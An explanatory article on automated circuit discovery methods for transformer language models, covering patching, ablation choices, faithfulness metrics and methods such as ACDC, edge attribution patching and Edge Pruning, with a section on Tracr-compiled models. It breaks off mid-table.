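# Why automated circuit discovery methods transfer poorly beyond the tasks they were built on

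## What a circuit is and how software searches for one

A circuit is the set of parts in a neural network, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. Automated circuit discovery is a group of techniques for finding circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the most time-consuming stage of that work.

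Faster methods followed, most of them developed and tuned on a few tasks, usually in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. Their results often change when someone adjusts a setting, rewords the prompts or switches to another model. This is partly because of what "circuit" means in practice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use it as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They note that its contents vary with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

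### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, like most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding of the token and then passes through twelve layers. In each layer, twelve attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Every head and MLP reads the stream and adds its output back to it. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities.

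Because components only add to the stream, the input to any one of them is a sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, express the output of component i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding. Each term of the sum becomes an edge in the graph, from the node that wrote it to the node that reads it. A head in layer 2 therefore has a direct edge to a head in layer 9, whatever happens in between.

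Each head reads from the stream through three inputs. The query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them, so by convention each head has three sets of incoming edges. In GPT-2 Small this makes 31,320 edges into the 144 heads, 1,014 into the 12 MLPs and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges. Some researchers draw the graph differently, taking single neurons as nodes or giving each head a separate node for every token position.

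### What counts as a task

A task consists of a set of clean prompts that elicit a behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a metric. The best-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that "John" and "Mary" become about equally likely. Their metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

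In the Greater-Than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should complete the year with a number above 41. The metric is the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of the endings 00 to 41. The corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01, which removes the basis for favoring endings above 41.

Besides supplying a baseline, the corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Replacing the names in an IOI sentence with other names, while keeping its structure, locates the components that represent the names, whereas replacing only the repeated name with a new one locates those that respond to the repetition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark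 for interpretability methods, write that the contrasting input "defines the task to a large extent". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, the Greater-Than circuit can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting year ends in "01" or "00".

### Activation patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching. For one component and one pair of prompts it runs as follows.

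1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's output with the stored one and let all later components recompute.
4. Compare the metric with its value in step 2.

If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.0, the component carried information that the answer depended on. Patching the edge from node u to node v gives v the corrupted version of u's output, while every other node still gets the clean version.

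Patching in this direction, from corrupted to clean, is called noising and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising finds both, but noising A alone has no visible effect because B still works. Real models contain such redundancy. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over part of the IOI task when someone disables the main ones. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses the general problem in idealised cases with polynomial interactions up to the third degree. For one simple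 type of connection, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of possible interaction when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

Ablation means removing a component's signal, and researchers do it in three main ways. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, which deletes everything the component contributes, including any constant amount that later layers rely on. Zero has no special meaning inside a trained network, and substituting it can push the network into states it never normally reaches, causing it to fail even when the component had nothing to do with the task.

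Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, replaces it with the activation from another prompt, normally the corrupted one, which removes only what differs between the two prompts.

A hypothetical MLP raises the logits of all names whenever a sentence calls for a name. Zero ablation removes this contribution. Mean ablation over IOI sentences and resampling from the "Sally" prompt both preserve it, because those sentences also call for a name. A search that uses zeros may therefore include the MLP in the circuit, while a search that resamples leaves it out, and each result is correct for the ablation used. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because the network actually produces the substituted values. Hanna and colleagues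 also use it, though they expect mean ablation to give similar results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) casts doubt on that expectation by reporting that small variations in ablation produce significantly different scores.

### How to score a circuit

To test a whole circuit, one ablates everything outside it at once. Each node then receives the current signal along edges in the circuit and the substituted signal along all others. A faithful circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under these conditions. With m for the metric, C for the circuit, G for the full model and ∅ for the model with every edge ablated, the usual score is

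faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 2.9 for the circuit. The circuit's score is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means it recovers 80% of the logit difference lost to ablation.

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some heads push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. With a logit difference of 4.4, it would score 1.3. A circuit that keeps those heads but omits the ones that supply the answer might reach a logit difference of only 0.2, below that of the fully ablated model, and score −0.1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model, where many more components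 apparently belonged in the circuit. Scores can also be extreme when the full model barely distinguishes a clean prompt from its corrupted partner, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small absolute error produces a very large ratio. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that very poor scores on individual prompts often result from this definition and are weak evidence about the circuit.

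Logit difference has a rival in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares entire output distributions. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't improve its score by outperforming the model. However, the metric penalises every deviation, including those unrelated to John or Mary. Practitioners disagree about which metric to use. Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the least flawed of those they tried. When an early version of ACDC maximised logit difference on IOI instead, the value fluctuated between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, while the reference circuit scored 3.55. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference because it isolates the behaviour of interest and grows roughly in proportion to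 what each component adds to the residual stream. They warn that it also rises when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's.

A faithfulness score applies to a circuit of a particular size, and larger circuits generally score higher. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 0.85 threshold, taking the smallest circuit that reaches it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports circuit size at several thresholds. Mueller and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by computing faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They then calculate the area under the resulting curve (CPR, where higher is better) and the area between the curve and the line at 1 (CMD, where lower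 is better).

CPR gives credit for scores above 1, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) splits it into the area up to 1 and the excess. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly including components that work against the answer. Hanna and colleagues also note that many different circuits may reach the same faithfulness, so a high score does not single out one circuit.

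### Three ways to search

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs, so no program can try them all. Existing methods take one of three main shortcuts.

ACDC prunes the graph one edge at a time. It starts with H, a copy of the full graph G, and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node it cuts an incoming edge provisionally, by feeding the corrupted activation through it, and applies a test:

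KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

ACDC permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than the threshold τ, and otherwise keeps it. For example, with a τ of 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.200, ACDC removes an edge if the divergence would rise to 0.206, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.230. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, and no value of τ is inherently correct.

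ACDC compares each deletion with the current subgraph, so small losses can accumulate, and the order in which it tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. Fifty deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.006 raise it by 0.3 in total. If either of two edges would suffice, ACDC removes the one it reaches first, because the other still suffices, and then keeps the other. It measures the effect of each deletion without approximation, but it needs a fresh run of the model for every edge.

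Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate how much the loss L, such as the negative of the task metric, would change if the edge from u to v carried its corrupted activation:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges. The user then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores, so k has the same role as τ in ACDC.

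Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect from the slope at one point, so the estimate can be inaccurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). In the worst case, the loss is flat at the clean activation and steep further along, so an important edge gets a score near zero. KL divergence is always flat at the clean activation because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Every gradient there is zero, so plain EAP cannot use it.

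EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

The symbols z and z′ without subscripts stand for the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on m blends of the two. Five steps proved enough, which takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP. The result is still an approximation, and Wu and colleagues point out that the formula weights every step equally even if most of an activation's change happens in one of them. Their variant, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step. In the tests by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate patching effects with less error than EAP, but it was better at picking out the few dozen edges that mattered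 most.

After scoring the edges, a method must still choose which ones form the circuit. Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges, and then discard any node left without inputs or without outputs. On a test of subject–verb agreement, this pruning left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty.

The third approach keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each part to keep. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced Subnetwork Probing to test what linguistic information a model contains. The method minimises the task loss plus a penalty, λ times the expected number of non-zero mask values, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by masking components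 instead of weights, training on KL divergence, and using the mask to blend clean activations with corrupted ones.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge its own mask s. The edge then carries

s · y + (1 − s) · ỹ

where y is the current output of the source node and ỹ its output on the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts all the masks together to bring the circuit's predictions close to the model's, while a penalty drives the share of removed edges towards a target. The masks come from a random distribution that the method stretches slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips, which allows them to settle at exactly either value. A final cut-off, for example 0.5, turns what remains into a yes or no for each edge. Because the masks change together, the method can take account of edges that matter only in combination. It pays for this in memory, and CodeLlama-13B required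 32 high-end H100 processors.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed one method from each family on IOI sentences from 30 templates, with about 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | too slow to run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the comparison fixes its number of training steps. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. Syed and colleagues counted how many edges of hand-made circuits each method recovered, and by that measure EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks.

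### Two meanings of transfer

Transfer can refer to the method or to the circuit. Method transfer means that the search procedure, run again on a new task or model, also finds a small and faithful circuit there. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* relies on method transfer when it takes EAP-IG from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Circuit transfer means that a circuit, with its edges fixed, stays faithful on inputs that were not used to find it.

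Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuit transfer in CodeLlama-13B on logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". They found one circuit using prompts that give an instruction and another using prompts that give worked examples. The circuit from worked examples answered 87.25% of questions correctly on worked-example prompts and 75.75% on instruction prompts, where the full model answered 82% correctly. Transfer between two tasks can also work better in one direction than the other. Hanna and colleagues took a circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and ran it on matching capitals to countries, where its faithfulness was 0.61. The circuit for capitals scored 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which may fully explain the difference.

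Evidence on one kind of transfer is not enough to establish the other. A method might find an excellent circuit for every new phrasing of a task, while each of those circuits fails on all the other phrasings. It might also find a different set of edges for each phrasing, even though every set works on all of them. And a method can fail on a new model because it needs too much compute or approximates poorly, so its failure doesn't show whether the model has a compact circuit for the task.

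Transfer has been tested less than the number of methods suggests. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) collect thirteen discovery algorithms in a software library, *CircuitKIT*. They have tested six across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but have so far validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. Eleven of the thirteen need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and Seth and colleagues think the work of writing good pairs is the bottleneck that has kept the field close to its standard tasks.

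### What the user decides before the search begins

No current method takes a model and the name of a behaviour and returns a circuit. Someone must first settle at least the following:

- the graph: whether nodes are heads and MLPs, neurons or something else, and whether each token position gets its own node
- the clean prompts: how many, from how many templates, and whether to average scores over all of them or treat each template separately
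- the corrupted prompts, and with them the difference that the search can detect
- the metric that guides the search, and the one that scores the result, which may differ
- the ablation: zero, mean or resample
- the search method and its internal settings, such as the order in which ACDC visits edges, the number of steps in EAP-IG or the training schedule for a mask
- the threshold, edge budget or sparsity penalty that fixes the size of the circuit
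- the rule for components that work against the right answer: ranking edges by absolute score admits them, ranking by signed score leaves them out
- the unit of evaluation: whether the test keeps only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of each selected node, which makes for a larger and more forgiving circuit

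## Six tasks, six sets of choices: the original tests of ACDC

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on six tasks, five of which already had a reference circuit. Researchers had traced three of these circuits by hand. The other two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of small transformers.

| Task | What the model does | Model | Task metric | Edges in reference circuit |
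|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | Logit difference | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | Completes a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | Probability difference | 262 |
| Docstring | Picks the next argument to document in a Python function | Four layers, no MLPs | Logit difference | 37 |
| Proportion | Gives the share of x's so far in a list | Two layers, compiled | Squared error | 10 |
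| Reverse | Reverses a list | Three layers, compiled | Squared error | 15 |
| Induction | Repeats an earlier sequence: "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley" | Two layers, no MLPs | Negative log-probability | none |

Each task also needed its own corrupted prompts. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template and corrupted them by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives away the milk. This removes the original names as well as the repetition, whereas the "Sally" prompts of Hanna and colleagues remove only the repetition. For Docstring, they randomised the variable names. For the compiled models, they paired each input with a different one and also had to scramble the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Without that step, ACDC missed every component that depends only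 on position, because position was the same in the original and corrupted runs.

### Scoring against known circuits

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and compared each resulting circuit with a reference circuit using two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the reference edges that ACDC kept, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it kept. Plotting one against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises performance across thresholds. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold returns exactly the reference circuit, and random selection would give about 0.5. The researchers joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which lowers the area when there are few points.

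A low false positive rate can still mean many wrong edges. This version of the GPT-2 Small graph has 32,923 edges, so a 1% rate on IOI means about 319 edges outside the reference.

The table gives ACDC's AUC for each combination of metric and ablation. KL divergence does not apply to the compiled models because their outputs are not probability distributions.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
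|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, the settings that Conmy and colleagues prefer, ACDC beat both older methods they tried, Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), on all three language tasks. HISP ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the top k. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869, Subnetwork Probing 0.823 and HISP 0.789. When all three optimised logit difference instead, HISP led with 0.836 and ACDC came last with 0.589. HISP's IOI score stayed between 0.789 and 0.836 across all four combinations of settings, so ACDC reached a higher score than HISP but was much more sensitive to the settings.

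ACDC worked better with the opposite ablation on the compiled models. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did badly when it used corrupted activations, because the edges that matter in these models depend on what replaces their signal.

The paper's abstract highlights a result from Greater-Than. ACDC selected 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-found circuit and about a quarter of its 262 edges. This is strong evidence that the search can find real structure, but it comes from a single run, with a threshold of 0.01585 and probability difference as the metric. Over the whole threshold sweep, the AUC for this task and metric was only 0.461.

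### What changed the results

ACDC did worse on IOI and Greater-Than with the task metrics because a search can push such a metric above the full model's value. On IOI, some sparse subgraphs reached a logit difference above 15, while the full model's is about 4. Such subgraphs misrepresent the model because they perform the task better than it does.

On the Docstring task, by contrast, ACDC worked well with the task's own metric. Conmy and colleagues write that it worked better than with KL divergence, but their AUC figures support this only for zero ablation. With corrupted activations, KL divergence was slightly ahead. The choice of ablation mattered more than the choice of metric. When ACDC optimised logit difference at a threshold of 0.067, it found a 98-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.67 using corrupted activations, and a 177-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 3.35 using zeros.

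The order in which ACDC visited edges affected its results on induction. On the other tasks, it went through the heads of a layer from the highest number to the lowest, but on induction it needed the reverse order to do well. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so a user could not tell from a new task which order to choose.

ACDC also had trouble with negative heads, which push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the human IOI circuit. At a threshold of 0.0575, on a graph that did not separate the heads' three inputs, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the human circuit of 26 but none of them negative name movers. At 0.00398, on the more detailed graph, it kept 443 edges, including some between two negative heads, but also several heads absent from the human study. With logit difference as the metric, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because deleting them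 raises the score. Removing them does change the KL divergence, but so little that a threshold low enough to keep them also keeps much else.

### Two edges that do the same job

Which edges ACDC keeps can depend on the threshold and the order in which it visits them. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, so that removing either one alone raises the KL divergence by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 1.2.

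With a threshold of 0.02, ACDC tests A first, measures a rise of 0.01 and deletes A. With A gone, deleting B would add another 1.19, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have deleted B and kept A. The two possible circuits are equally faithful, but they share no edges on this part of the graph. Their Jaccard index there, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits, is therefore 0.

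A method that scores each edge separately against the full model gives A and B a score of 0.01 each. At the same threshold, it deletes both, and the divergence rises by 1.2. If the threshold is below 0.01, either method keeps both edges, along with every other edge that has a similar effect. If it is above 1.19, ACDC also deletes both. ACDC can therefore return A, B, both or neither, depending on the settings.

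Conmy and colleagues built a real network with this property. Its MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of two heads, each 0 or 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head is active, which makes it an OR gate. On a prompt where both heads were active, ACDC kept one of them, and Subnetwork Probing kept one plus several unnecessary nodes. HISP kept neither. With both heads active, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, where the slope is zero, so a gradient assigns no importance to either head.

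In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to three kinds of connection. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums the contributions of its inputs. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising misses the inputs of OR gates and denoising misses the inputs of AND gates, while both find the inputs of ADDERs. Denoising would therefore find both A and B, because restoring either one lowers the divergence from 1.2 to 0.01.

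Chen and colleagues propose to fix this by running both searches and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDERs. In language models, the OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. The fix still depends on thresholds, because the two searches must be equally strict. Otherwise, the comparison misclassifies some ADDERs as AND or OR gates, so Chen and colleagues added a score to detect such a mismatch.

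### Choosing a threshold without a reference

When the circuit is already known, a researcher can sweep the threshold and pick the value that gives the closest match. On a new task there is no known circuit, so the researcher can't calculate true or false positive rates, an objection that Syed and colleagues also raise. AUC doesn't help in choosing a threshold either, because it summarises performance across all of them.

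Reusing a threshold from another task is risky. Conmy and colleagues' example circuits use thresholds from 0.00398 on IOI to 0.5623 on induction. Thresholds are also in the units of the metric, so 0.01 means something different for KL divergence than for logit difference.

Some later methods fix the size of the circuit instead. EAP keeps the top k edges, and Edge Pruning aims for a chosen share of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning's training usually stops a little short of its target, so they set targets above 100% of edges removed, up to 110% in GPT-2 Small and 120% in CodeLlama-13B. They then searched for the mask-value cut-off that gave the right number of edges, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. A fixed share may not suit every task, because tasks may need circuits of different sizes. The human circuits contain 0.8% of the edges for Greater-Than, 2.7% for Docstring and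 3.2% for IOI.

To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness of 0.85 and let the circuit size vary. They tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful enough, then took the smallest that met the threshold. This method needs no reference circuit, but it doesn't ensure that the circuit is complete, with every important component included, because a circuit can reach 0.85 without its negative heads or with only one of two redundant edges.

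Benchmarks avoid choosing a single circuit size by averaging over many, as Mueller and colleagues do. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition based on their benchmark, shows that the rule for selecting edges still matters. Ranking edges by absolute score is meant to include those that work against the answer, but it can admit too many of them and make the circuit less faithful. The entry therefore selects a set percentage of the circuit's edges from those with the highest positive scores, then chooses the rest by absolute score. It also rescores edges on resampled prompts to filter out those with unstable scores. The user must also choose the set percentage, and averaging over sizes is better suited to comparing methods than to producing a single circuit to study.

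Another option is to keep all the edges, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) does. The paper defines a "soft circuit" as the full list of edges with the effect of ablating each one, and compares two soft circuits by the correlation between their rankings. Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand. Grouping the subtasks into families still requires a cut-off. When a correlation of 0.4 was enough to link two subtasks, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and 80% of the families found at any cut-off emerged between 0.58 and 0.79. A separate plot of the soft circuits, which used no cut-off, also showed the five groups, so they are probably real. But a soft circuit still measures each edge alone, so it would give the redundant edges A and B the same small score.

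### Searching scrambled networks

A search that optimises hard enough might find a subgraph that looks faithful but is made of parts unrelated to the task. Earlier work had shown that even networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform well. Conmy and colleagues tested for this problem using "reset networks", which are trained models in which they permuted the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices and the bias terms of each MLP. This destroys the learned behaviour but preserves properties such as the average size of activations, which makes reset networks a closer comparison to trained models than untrained networks would be.

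The researchers then used each method to look for a subgraph of the scrambled network that imitated the original model. A reliable method should fail, because the algorithm is no longer there. On induction, every method came much closer to the original behaviour in the trained network than in the scrambled one, which shows that all of them respond to something the model has learned. However, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the scrambled network when they replaced activations with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The result favours ACDC, but the comparison used a two-layer model with only 305 edges.

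### How good are the human circuits?

AUC uses the human circuit as ground truth, but Conmy and colleagues warn that this circuit is not fully reliable. People who trace circuits by hand probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones. When ACDC's circuit differs from the human one, either could be wrong. In Docstring, ACDC kept a head that the human circuit's discoverers had at first left out and later added to improve performance.

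The edge lists also reflect decisions made after the original studies. The IOI study describes groups of heads and the connections between groups. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the next, then added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which produced the 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, the human circuit includes all the earlier connections into the query inputs of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by including only those from the early MLPs.

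For Docstring they measured how well the reference circuit itself works.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Human circuit, proposed edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Human circuit, eight heads with all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
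| ACDC, logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the human one and performs about as badly. In both, wrong arguments receive higher logits on average than the right one. The people who proposed the human circuit's 37 edges had no software to test them with. The larger ACDC circuits reproduce the model far better, but most of their additional edges count as false positives. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 on this task therefore measures how well it recovers a circuit that does not do the task on its own.

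### Later methods on the same tasks

Most successors to ACDC reported results on some or all of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and their ranking depends on how they are compared. EAP beat ACDC by AUC on two of the three tasks. Syed and colleagues still recommend using both methods, with EAP discarding most edges and ACDC testing the rest, because on Docstring this recovered the human-identified circuit better than EAP alone. EAP also detects negative heads in IOI, giving their edges scores of the opposite sign to those of the heads that supply the answer.

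EAP looked weaker when Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of overlap with manually found circuits. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. EAP's circuits shared many nodes with the manual ones, so a circuit can apparently contain most of the right components and still lack a few connections that the behaviour depends on.

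Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC on two versions of IOI. On the original version, which has a single template, Edge Pruning was only slightly more faithful than ACDC, and only when the circuits were very sparse. On a version with 30 templates, the gap was large. ACDC's sparsest circuits had a KL divergence above 0.69, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random, and Edge Pruning needed less than half as many edges as ACDC to be equally faithful. The two methods were close in how much their circuits overlapped with the human circuits, with Edge Pruning slightly ahead on IOI and slightly behind on Greater-Than. Edge Pruning also has its own form of the redundant-edge problem. Across 12 random starting points, its circuits were almost equally sparse and faithful, but pairs of them typically had a Jaccard index of only 0.5 to 0.7.

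The highest agreement with human circuits comes from CD-T, the method introduced in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). CD-T splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then uses a set of equations to follow the deviation through the network. A head counts as relevant if its deviation makes up a large part of the signal at the target. The measure ignores sign, which helps CD-T find the negative heads that ACDC tends to miss. CD-T's AUC averaged 97% over the three tasks, and it ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours.

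This comparison covers only attention heads, not MLPs or individual edges, so its AUCs are not comparable with the edge-level figures for ACDC. CD-T also has its own threshold, the number of heads to keep in each round, which Hsu and colleagues say takes some tuning. They too call the human circuits an imperfect standard, but in their faithfulness tests the human circuits outperformed CD-T and EAP circuits of the same size.

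## Compiled models: when the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Someone writes a compiled model's algorithm first and software turns it into weights, so nobody has to infer what the model does, as they would for a circuit found by hand. But a compiled model can still have more than one correct circuit. This is true of both compiled models in the ACDC tests, which were built with the software introduced in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023). As a result, ACDC recovered the two circuits perfectly with one ablation and badly with another.

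### From a program to a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, as an attention head does, a program uses `select`, which sets which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate`, which averages the values found there.

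Compilation takes six steps. Tracr must:

1. trace the program into a graph with one node per operation
2. work out which values each variable can take
3. translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head
4. assign these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on
5. give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and connect the blocks
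6. write out the weight matrices.

The blocks come from a hand-engineered library. An MLP whose inputs are categories is a lookup table. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by a large number, 100 by default, so that a head spreads its attention evenly over the selected positions and gives almost none to the rest. Every layer has both an attention part and an MLP, and if the program doesn't need one of them, that part does nothing.

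### The X-Proportion model

X-Proportion outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are x. Its program has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives every x a 1 and every other token a 0. The first layer's MLP does this.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position read from itself and all earlier positions. The second layer's attention head does this through its query and key inputs.
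- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros at those positions. The same head does this through its value input.

The first layer's head and the second layer's MLP do nothing. On the input a, x, b, x, the computation runs as follows.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | x | b | x |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head reads | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
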